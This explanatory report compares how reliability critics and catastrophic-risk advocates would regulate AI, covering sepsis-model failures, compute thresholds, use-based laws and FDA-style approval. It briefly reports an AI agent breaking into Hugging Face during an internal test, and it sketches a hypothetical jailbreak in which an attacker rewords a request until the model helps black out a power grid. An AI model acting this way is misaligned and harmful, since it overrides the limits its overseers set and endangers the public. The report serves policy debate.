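# How AI reliability critics and catastrophic-risk advocates would regulate AI

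## Two accounts of AI danger and the rules that follow from them

People who want more AI regulation fear different things. Reliability critics hold that the main danger of AI is that people entrust important tasks to unreliable systems. They tend to ask for approval before sale, bans on particular uses, human review of decisions, and liability when things go wrong. Catastrophic-risk advocates hold that policy should first prevent mass-casualty misuse of advanced AI or the loss of human control over it. They want special rules for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), including tests for dangerous capabilities and licences for developers. This report uses both names for convenience, though few of the people they describe use them, and members of each group disagree with one another about a good deal.

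### A missed diagnosis and a blackout

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score passes a set level. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites past research on admitted patients, which found that at the standard settings the model flagged only 33% of the patients who had sepsis, and that only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

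Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, explain part of the failure in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors give antibiotics to patients they think have sepsis, so this input made the model look accurate in Epic's own tests. But in hospitals, the model was meant to warn doctors before they recognized sepsis themselves, when this information did not yet exist.

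Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems and found that it performed better than the first version at every one. Its correct alerts typically came before clinicians recognised sepsis, by a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours depending on the site. But when the alarm was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the encounters it flagged involved sepsis. The score threshold needed to catch that 60% also ranged from 14 at one system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting might get very different results. By Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

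Wong and colleagues measured the tool's predictions but not patient deaths, so we cannot tell from their figures how many patients it harmed. But it is easy to see how it could do harm. A nurse who is reassured when no alarm sounds will look less closely at a patient the model missed, and staff who get many false alarms may start to ignore the true ones. The obvious remedy is domain validation, which means testing a system with the buyer's intended task, users and conditions.

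In a hypothetical case, a company trains a general-purpose model to write and debug software. This also makes the model good at finding security flaws in the control systems of electricity utilities, although nobody trained it for that and the company's testers did not think to check. The company trains the model to refuse requests for help with hacking, then releases it. An attacker words a request so that the model complies, or obtains a stolen copy, and uses the model to black out a region.

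Each step matches a problem that *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) makes central to its case for new law. Dangerous capabilities can appear without anyone intending or noticing them. Developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once many people have access to it. Models also spread. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its language model LLaMA, and within a week users had posted the trained parameters online against Meta's terms. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that automated flaw-finding might end up helping defenders more than attackers, if defenders use it quickly and well.

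If the sepsis model did harm, it did so by failing, whereas the hypothetical model does harm by working. Local testing by the utility would not help, because the attacker chose the model and the utility never saw it. An alarm that catches one case in ten is useless to a hospital, but an attacker who can easily try again may be content with one success in ten. Reliability critics have plenty of evidence that AI systems are unreliable, but that evidence does not by itself show that the same systems are harmless when used by an attacker.

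### The reliability critics

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives perhaps the most developed version of the first diagnosis. Its lead author, Deborah Raji, is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. The paper argues that policymakers and many critics of AI assume that AI products work. Ethics guidelines warn about malicious people misusing functional products. Guidelines on trust focus on how to make the public trust AI systems, and seldom on how to make the systems deserve that trust. Auditors of hiring software check whether it selects enough applicants from each protected group, but rarely whether it can pick good employees.

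To show that the premise is often false, the four authors started from a public repository of more than 800 AI controversies and kept 283 cases, from 2012 to 2021, in which a failure of the technology had caused the reported harm. They sorted the failures into four kinds:

- **Impossible tasks.** Researchers claimed to predict criminality from a photograph of a face, where no real connection exists for a model to learn.
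- **Engineering failures.** Idaho built a formula to set Medicaid assistance for people with disabilities after throwing out two-thirds of the records because of errors, and recipients then reported sudden deep cuts.
- **Failures after deployment.** Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's facial recognition searches, which made false matches much more likely.
- **False claims by sellers.** The start-up ScaleFactor advertised AI that would replace accountants, while dozens of human accountants did most of the work.

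On this account, regulators can start by asking whether a product works, which is simpler and more measurable than weighing its benefits against its harms. That weighing invites long disputes about values, but a product that does not work has little benefit to weigh. Laws against deceptive selling and defective goods already cover such products, so a good part of AI policy could begin with enforcing them.

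Raji and her co-authors selected the 283 cases for failure, from a list that journalists had helped to compile, so the cases cannot be used to estimate what share of AI products fail. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are sympathetic, make a similar complaint about incident databases in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, because news coverage is selective. The cases do establish that serious failures have occurred in benefits, policing, medicine and housing, and that officials often bought or kept the systems without checking them.

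Raji and colleagues also called the fear of losing control of an intelligent machine "extremely premature", because a system has to work before it can work too well. They were judging the systems of 2022, and their argument weakens as systems improve. It also never applied as well to misuse, because of the point above about repeated attempts.

Other reliability critics approach the subject differently. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, has long criticised language models and has begun proposing institutions to oversee them. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI will change society over decades, much as electricity did, and that most of its risks arise when people deploy it rather than when they develop it. In June 2023 they called for compulsory transparency reports from generative AI companies. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation in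 New York, presses for public control over AI companies. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, is a safety engineer who has written on military uses of AI. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and former Navy pilot, has worked on the regulation of self-driving cars. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote *The AI Con* (2025), which disputes the industry's claims for its products. They and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru object as much to the treatment of workers and the concentration of power as to bad predictions, so a more accurate system would not satisfy them.

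### The catastrophic-risk advocates

*Frontier AI Regulation* had 24 authors from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and they stated that not all of them endorsed every claim. They proposed three building blocks: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that governments can see what developers are doing, and a way to make developers comply. To secure compliance, they described increasingly strict measures, from voluntary certification to fines to licences. They thought licences were appropriate only for the highest-risk activities, and said that licensing the systems of 2023 might burden developers more than the danger justified. They also wrote that governments should urgently address harms from existing systems, and welcomed work on protecting society against misuse, such as screening orders for synthetic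 DNA.

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of modern machine learning, is probably the best-known scientist in this group. Stuart Russell, of Berkeley, summed up the worry about loss of control in his July 2023 testimony to the US Senate, when he asked how people can permanently keep power over entities that will become more powerful than they are (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*). Unlike the blackout, this danger does not require an attacker.

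The heads of frontier laboratories have voiced the same concerns. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement, along with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). The same month, Altman asked Congress for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" (quoted in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*). Many reliability critics distrust this support, because a licence that a large company can afford may keep out a small one. The suspicion is reasonable, but a rule is not necessarily bad because a company benefits from it.

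PauseAI, a campaign group, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley, take the strictest position. They consider licensing too weak and want governments to agree to halt the development of more capable systems.

### The pause letter and the reply

The two groups clashed in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to human existence, published an open letter on AI. The signatories of the letter, reprinted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared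 safety protocols. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not mean to stop AI research in general or the use of products already on sale.

Bengio and Russell signed, along with Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The Decoder noted that Marcus signed too, which is unsurprising, since someone who thinks a technology is unreliable has a good reason to want its makers to slow down.

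On 31 March Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied through the DAIR Institute (2023), which Gebru founded. The letter had cited their 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought that hype and fearmongering overshadowed them. They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" directs attention to imagined risks and away from present ones: exploited workers, the mass taking of data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They said it also encourages people to trust what chatbots produce and shifts responsibility from companies to machines. They wanted the law to require developers to disclose training data and model designs. They also wanted developers to be accountable for what their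 products generate, and the people whom AI affects to have a say, from gig workers to immigrants at automated borders.

The reply's central claim, that concern about future catastrophe crowds out concern about present harm, is plausible because legislators have limited time, but its four authors offered no evidence for it. Mitchell raised a more practical difficulty in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. Anyone who wants to regulate models by their power has to resolve that difficulty.

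Marcus and Altman both testified to a Senate subcommittee that May. Marcus asked for a new agency and, according to Fox News' *Altman discusses his 'greatest fears' for AI at Senate hearing*, for a safety review before wide release, like the one the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires for drugs. Less than a month later, in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Narayanan and Kapoor rejected licences for building advanced models, arguing that bad actors would ignore them and large firms would benefit. Marcus is therefore closer to Altman than to his fellow critics on whether developers should need government approval.

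### Six parts of a regulation

The table divides a regulation into six parts and gives each group's usual position on each part, though individual members may differ.

| Part | What it settles | Reliability critics | Catastrophic-risk advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which systems or companies come under the rule | The setting of use, such as a hospital, a court or a hiring office | The power of the model, often judged by the computation that went into training it |
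| Permission | Whether anyone must say yes first | Approval before sale (Marcus); no licences for building models (Narayanan and Kapoor) | A licence to release a frontier model, and perhaps to train one |
| Test | What evidence a developer must produce | Domain validation | Dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do something seriously harmful |
| Prohibition | What nobody may do | Bans on named uses, such as inferring criminality from faces | Bans on named capabilities; for some, a halt to training |
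| Human review | What people must be able to check or change | Individual decisions about patients, applicants or suspects | The behaviour of the model itself, including whether people can correct or stop it |
| Liability | Who pays after harm | Sellers and users of defective systems | Developers whose models contribute to mass harm |

A legislator cannot always address both dangers by adopting both sets of rules. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that transparency helps whichever side is right, but that some defences against one danger make the other worse. Limiting advanced AI to a few supervised firms might contain a model that could escape control, but it would also concentrate power and leave many products dependent on the same few models, with the same flaws.

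The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, draws on both accounts. Its first layer bans a short list of uses, including social scoring and, with exceptions, emotion recognition at work and in schools. The second covers high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing, for which providers must manage risks, document the system, reach a suitable level of accuracy and make human oversight possible. The third covers general-purpose models, whatever their use. Developers must document these models, and if a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Lawmakers added this third layer while negotiating over the European Commission's 2021 draft. Raji and colleagues gave that draft some credit for requiring performance checks before sale, but complained that it focused mainly on other concerns. Under the final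 Act, a firm that sells a CV-screening tool built on another company's large model falls under the second layer, and the model's developer falls under the third.

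## What brings a system under regulation: training compute or the setting of use

Margaret Mitchell objected to the pause letter because nobody could say what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. Several governments have settled on a rough answer based on training compute, the total amount of arithmetic used in the whole training process. It is usually given in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. Catastrophic-risk advocates tend to favour such thresholds. Reliability critics would rather base regulation on where people use a system, since a model trained with very little compute can still help decide who sees a doctor first.

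The EU regulates AI systems based on both their training compute and the setting in which they are used. According to the think tank CERRE (2025), lawmakers added compute thresholds to the AI Act after ChatGPT and similar models appeared partway through the negotiations.

### Counting the arithmetic

A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. This gives a rule of thumb:

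training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training one with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta released models of roughly these sizes in 2024.

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The smaller model's training took 63% of that amount, and the larger model's took almost four times that amount. Neither reaches 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53 and in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked.

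Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip at its rated speed performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ floating-point operations (FLOP) in a week. At that rate, about a thousand chips would need a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. They estimate that the computing costs roughly $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million for 10²⁶, not counting staff or experiments.

The total also depends on which stages of training one counts. Pre-training is the long first run over a mass of text, and post-training covers the later stages, such as fine-tuning, that shape how the model behaves. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They noted that fine-tuning usually added about 1%, and that other companies fine-tune the same model so often that recounting each time would be a nuisance. The AI Act's preamble also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training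 data, a difference that seemed minor in 2024.

The European Commission (2025) issued guidelines on these rules in July 2025, with an annex on training compute. The guidelines add a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, above which a model generally counts as general-purpose if it can generate text, audio, images or video, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. A model that can only transcribe speech does not count, however much compute its training took. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it. The developer can then use evidence about the model's capabilities to contest the presumption that it poses systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The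 Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk.

Most companies that adapt someone else's model do not take on a developer's duties. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports that, as a rough guide, a company takes on those duties if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 405-billion-parameter model, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which alone exceeds the systemic-risk threshold. Fine-tuning at the usual 1% of training compute would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, so a firm that adapts the model for hospitals would fall far below the one-third mark.

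### The threshold as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, both then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". More compute tends to make a model better at predicting text, which tends to bring more capabilities, and more capabilities tend to bring more risk, but each of these links is loose.

Catastrophic-risk advocates defend a training-compute threshold because a regulator can learn the figure early and with little effort. Developers plan large training runs, so they can estimate the total before they start, and a regulator can ask for protection against theft while training is still under way. Companies that rent out computing power can check the figure without seeing the model's design. The measure is also hard to game, because a developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model, whereas a developer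 may be able to get a low score on a capability test without weakening the model. And because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts universities and most start-ups.

Capability tests reveal more about a model's risks than its training compute does, but nobody can run them before the model exists, they take a lot of work, and they can miss capabilities the model has. Heim and Koessler therefore propose two stages. Training compute determines which developers must notify the government and test their models, and the test results determine which safeguards they need. A regulator may require some precautions at the first stage, as long as the developer can drop them if the tests go well.

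*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that if a threshold makes a company register a harmless model, the company loses very little and the government still learns something. The paper would less readily defend using compute as grounds for forbidding a release. This seems right, so the strength of any objection to a threshold depends on what happens to a developer who crosses it. In the EU, the consequences are substantial, since the developer must reduce risks and secure the model as well as notify regulators.

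### Where training compute misleads

The fullest critique is Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), written while she ran the research arm of Cohere, a company that builds language models. She argues that no government has justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over any other number, and that the link between compute and performance is changing too fast for a fixed threshold to work. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed the older BLOOM, with 176 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best daily score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

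Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes as much compute as one with 40 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. The comparison with BLOOM also sets a newer model against an older one. Heim and Koessler accept that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability, but they claim that with the methods available at any given time, more compute produces a more capable model. A milder version of Hooker's conclusion still holds. If methods keep improving, the models just below a fixed threshold will become more capable every year.

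Compute thresholds are harder to defend for biological models. The 2023 order set a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Hooker points out that one such model exceeded this threshold sixfold without clearly being more dangerous than its predecessors, and that a developer could avoid it by keeping biological data below half of the total. Heim and Koessler do not firmly defend it. They say that researchers know much less about how specialised biological tools improve with compute, and that these tools need about a hundred times less of it, so the rule could cover many laboratories. Compute may therefore be least useful as a trigger for regulation in a field that greatly worries catastrophic-risk advocates.

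In distillation, a developer uses the output of a large "teacher" model to train a much smaller "student", which may be nearly as capable with far less training compute of its own. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes how a student could stay below the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Fenwick, a law firm, responds that the Act also allows regulators to classify a model by its capabilities, using benchmarks and other indicators. The Act's preamble also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, though it is unclear how much of the teacher's own training this should include.

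These answers work best against a company that regulators are already watching. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* estimates that frontier capabilities become widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. A threshold that covers only the first model with a dangerous capability may therefore give a government some months of useful warning, but it will not stop the capability from spreading.

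A model can often do better if it works through a problem at length, or tries many answers and keeps the best. Whoever runs the model decides how much computation to spend on this, after the developer has reported a training total. Hooker cites estimates that such techniques, together with others applied after training, can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ with enough computation at run time. He also finds that the EU, US and UK schemes he reviews place no duties on run-time computation.

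Heim and Koessler reply that regulators should choose a threshold with the finished product in mind, and could set it about ten times lower to allow for future techniques. They expect these techniques to help large models at least as much as small ones, so the ranking of models would change little. A tenfold margin would cover only the lower end of the range Hooker cites, and it would fall well short of Ansari's hundredfold.

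OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is a concrete example of the problem. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, concludes that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, although it did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search. The exact totals are uncertain. Epoch AI explains that developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training, but new post-training methods let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training can instead spend $20 million and $2 million.

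This counts against Heim and Koessler's advice to leave post-training out of the total. It is a weaker objection to compute thresholds in general, for two reasons. First, Epoch expected the dip to be temporary, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon make up much of the total. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. Second, a model can use less compute than its predecessor and still be far above the EU's threshold. By Epoch's count, most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a common outside estimate, these models took less than 6 × 10²⁵. The EU's threshold would probably have covered many of them, but a threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed them.

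Counting training compute more accurately would not satisfy the reliability critics, because even a small model can do harm in an important setting. Idaho's faulty formula for disability assistance needed almost no computing power. Hooker also argues that harm depends on the whole system around a model, and Governor Gavin Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing California's SB 1047 in 2024.

Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, agree that most requirements in a full system of AI regulation should not depend on compute. They want rules against discrimination in hiring, education and public services to depend on the application, and they would keep compute out of liability law. Their remaining disagreement with Hooker is about priorities. Hooker notes that governments have few technical staff, and that thresholds direct their attention towards future models and away from those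 already in use. Defenders of thresholds can reply that a threshold involves only a handful of companies and so should not need many staff, but this reply is weaker now that more models cross the threshold.

### Which way to move the line

By April 2026, tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP within months, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The European Commission can change the number without reopening the whole AI Act, but it had not committed to doing so, although experts and national governments had urged it to. France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, and Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. LexisNexis'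 *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that made a review of the threshold one of the Commission's priorities for 2026 but postponed work on other criteria for systemic risk, which leaves compute as the main criterion for now.

Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If it marks a level of capability that regulators consider dangerous, it should fall as methods improve, because developers will reach that level with less compute. But if it marks the limit of what anyone understands, it should rise, because regulators have had years to observe models like GPT-4 and can turn to newer ones. The AI Act's text leans towards the second reading, since it defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models. On this reading, a higher threshold can be good policy as well as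 a favour to industry, but only if experience has shown that the models it no longer covers are safe enough.

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep a threshold up to date:

- Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a series for the Commission's research centre, recommend regular reviews, and notification at the point when a developer commits resources to pre-training.
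- Hooker would replace the fixed number with a relative one. Regulators would rank models on an index of several measures and examine roughly the top 5% to 10% each year. This adjusts itself, but a developer could not know before training whether its model would make the list, and so the rule would lose one of the main attractions of compute.
- Ansari would keep the thresholds as a first screen and add controls on how companies run models. He finds that 15 of the 20 mechanisms he reviews rest on technology already in commercial use, though he rates none of them adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Watching individual queries also intrudes on users' privacy in a way that counting training operations does not.
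- *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, from the same research centre, proposes a measure of how widely people use a model. A biased model with tens of millions of users can do a lot of harm without being especially capable.

### Uses, revenues and costs

Legislators can list the uses they want to regulate instead of setting a threshold for training compute. The AI Act's high-risk list includes the triage of emergency patients and decisions about public benefits, regardless of the model's size.

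Colorado shows that a use-based law can be hard to keep. Its 2024 act, the first comprehensive AI law in an American state, would have regulated "high-risk" systems, but the legislature replaced it before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that the new law, SB 26-189, starts on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it. The new law is still based on use, and applies to automated technology that materially influences "consequential decisions" about people. These cover employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care, education and essential government services, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026). DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the law keeps duties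 of transparency and documentation but drops the earlier duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

The definition of the technology is broad. Baker Botts' *Colorado Repeals and Replaces AI Act* describes it as anything that processes personal data and uses computation to generate output. Exemptions aside, a formula like Idaho's seems to fit the definition, even if nobody would call it AI.

Other proposals use the developer's size as a test. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 would cover companies that train very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The budget threshold can bring in a laboratory that builds a very capable model before it has many customers. The rules would apply to Anthropic but exempt smaller rivals, which partly answers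 the critics' suspicion of large companies that ask for regulation.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would cover AI systems based on both their training cost and their earnings. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would cover a system if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices and an operator that offers it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

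As computing gets cheaper, a threshold set in dollars automatically rises in FLOP terms. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. They cite evidence that the computing available per dollar from AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years, so after roughly four years the same sum would buy nearly 6 × 10²⁶. The rising threshold protects small firms, which could more easily reach a fixed FLOP threshold as prices fall. But it also exempts some models that a fixed FLOP threshold would cover, even though cheaper training does not make them safer.

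### A triage model and a chatbot

Suppose a small company sells hospitals a model that ranks emergency patients by urgency. The model has 10 million parameters and was trained on the equivalent of a billion tokens of patient data. Training took 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or about four cents' worth of computing. Suppose another company trained a frontier chatbot with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which cost about $140 million at the same prices. That company earns billions of dollars a year from the chatbot.

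| Trigger | Triage model | Chatbot | What the trigger misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP | Not covered | Covered | Small systems with important tasks; capable models that took less compute |
| Californian compute threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP | Not covered | Covered | The same, and probably most leading models of 2023 to 2025 |
| EU list of high-risk uses | Covered | Only for a listed use | Criminal misuse; accidents inside the developer's own laboratory |
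| Colorado's consequential decisions | Probably covered | Only if it materially influences such a decision | The same, and tools that staff consult but do not much rely on |
| Anthropic's revenue or research spending | Not covered | Covered | Strong models from smaller developers |
| AI Kill Switch Act's cost and earnings | Not covered | Covered after a year of large sales | New models; models that the developer keeps to itself |
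| Number of users | Not covered | Covered | Unreleased models; systems with few users and high stakes |

The EU's compute threshold is more than a hundred million times the compute used to train the triage model. No plausible revision would lower the threshold enough to cover the model, and one that did would also cover an enormous amount of ordinary software. Only the use-based triggers cover it. Those triggers don't cover the chatbot when someone asks it for help attacking the electricity grid, because an attacker's purpose is not on any list of products and no one is making a decision about a job applicant or a patient.

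Read literally, the earnings test in the AI Kill Switch Act leaves out a chatbot in its first months on sale, because the chatbot has no earnings from the previous year. Those are the months when its developer knows least about how people will misuse it. The test also leaves out systems that nobody outside the company can buy. Lieu and his co-sponsor introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That breach began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

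Nurses at a hospital without triage software might paste patients' notes into the chatbot and ask whom to see first. A compute threshold would already require the developer to test for dangerous capabilities, but those tests would not show whether the chatbot ranks this hospital's patients correctly. A use-based rule could require that evidence if the regulator found out about the practice. The two kinds of trigger cover different failures of the same system, so a government worried about both failures needs both triggers. Even then, a small developer could distil a capable model to below 10²⁵ FLOP and give it away to anyone, including attackers. None of the triggers in the table would reliably cover that model, and the EU would have to notice it and designate it by name.

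## Premarket approval modelled on drug regulation

Under premarket approval, a company may not sell a product until a regulator accepts evidence that it is safe and works. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has applied this rule to drugs for decades, and people who want a similar rule for AI often ask for "an FDA for AI". They mean different things by the phrase, and some objections apply much more to one version than to another.

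### How a drug reaches the market

Congress built up the FDA's powers gradually, usually after a disaster. A 1906 law dealt mainly with labels. In 1938, after a liquid medicine had poisoned more than a hundred people, Congress required companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it. In 1962, after thalidomide, a drug that women took for morning sickness, had caused severe birth defects, Congress required evidence that drugs work as well. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) describes this history and the process that came out of it, which runs roughly as follows:

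1. The company tests the drug on animals and then applies to test it on people. The application includes the animal results, the design of the study and the lead investigator's qualifications. An ethics board must also approve the study.
2. The company runs trials in three phases. Phase I looks for toxic effects, usually in a small number of healthy volunteers. Phases II and III test whether the drug is safe and effective in larger groups of people who have the disease. The company and the FDA agree on the end points, which are the outcomes that will count as success. The FDA may accept a quicker substitute, such as a shrinking tumour instead of a longer life.
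3. The company sends the FDA the trial results, a description of how it makes the drug, and a proposed label.
4. FDA staff weigh the benefits against the risks for the stated use. They might accept a side effect in a cancer drug that they would never accept in a headache pill.
5. If the FDA approves the drug, it settles the label with the company. It can also demand further trials or restrict distribution.
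6. Once the drug is on sale, the company must report serious and unexpected reactions within 15 days. The FDA can change the label, press for a recall, or take the drug off the market.

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell ask whether FDA-style approval would suit AI. Their paper, *An FDA for AI?* (2024), defines approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a regulator's power to veto a product based on the results. The veto gives a company a strong reason to run an expensive trial properly, because it cannot sell the drug otherwise, and without the trial the regulator would have little basis for a decision. Drug companies also make much of their money from their newest products, so a company that misleads the FDA today will need its approval again in a few years.

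The FDA has much less power after a drug goes on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, whose makers had promised 85 follow-up studies. Five years later, they had completed 26.

### The easier route for medical software

Most medical AI never goes through anything like drug approval. The FDA treats software that diagnoses or treats disease as a medical device, and it sorts devices into three classes by risk. Only the riskiest class, which includes many implants, normally needs full premarket approval. For most moderate-risk devices, the manufacturer seeks 510(k) clearance by showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. Manufacturers can often do this with laboratory tests or existing patient records, without a new clinical trial. The great majority of FDA-authorised AI devices took this route. Because each new device can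 be compared with the previous one, the FDA can end up clearing a device that differs greatly from any product tested on patients.

Some medical software avoids review. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that software may fall outside the definition of a device if it advises a professional who can independently review the basis for its advice. The FDA went further in its 2026 guidance, saying that it would not enforce device rules for some tools that recommend a single option, such as one particular antibiotic, according to the National Law Review. The new guidance also drops most of the earlier language on time-critical decisions. The 2022 version had listed sepsis alarms as an example of software that counts as a device. By then, Epic's first sepsis model, the best-known failure in medical AI, had spread to hundreds of US hospitals without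 FDA review.

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA had not previously set out a comprehensive approach to them. The FDA is taking comments until 19 October. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that the discussion paper sets no policy and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority to do what it describes.

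Older methods of testing may not work for generative AI, according to the paper. A program that looks for fractures in X-rays gives one of a few answers, and a manufacturer can check a representative sample of them. With generative AI, the FDA says, the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (RAPS, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The agency has therefore looked at how the medical profession assesses doctors, through exams, supervision and public reporting, according to MedTech Dive. A manufacturer might show benchmark results, confirm them in a clinic, and then keep monitoring the device. One measure of risk would be how independently the software acts, from offering information to treating patients without supervision (Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026).

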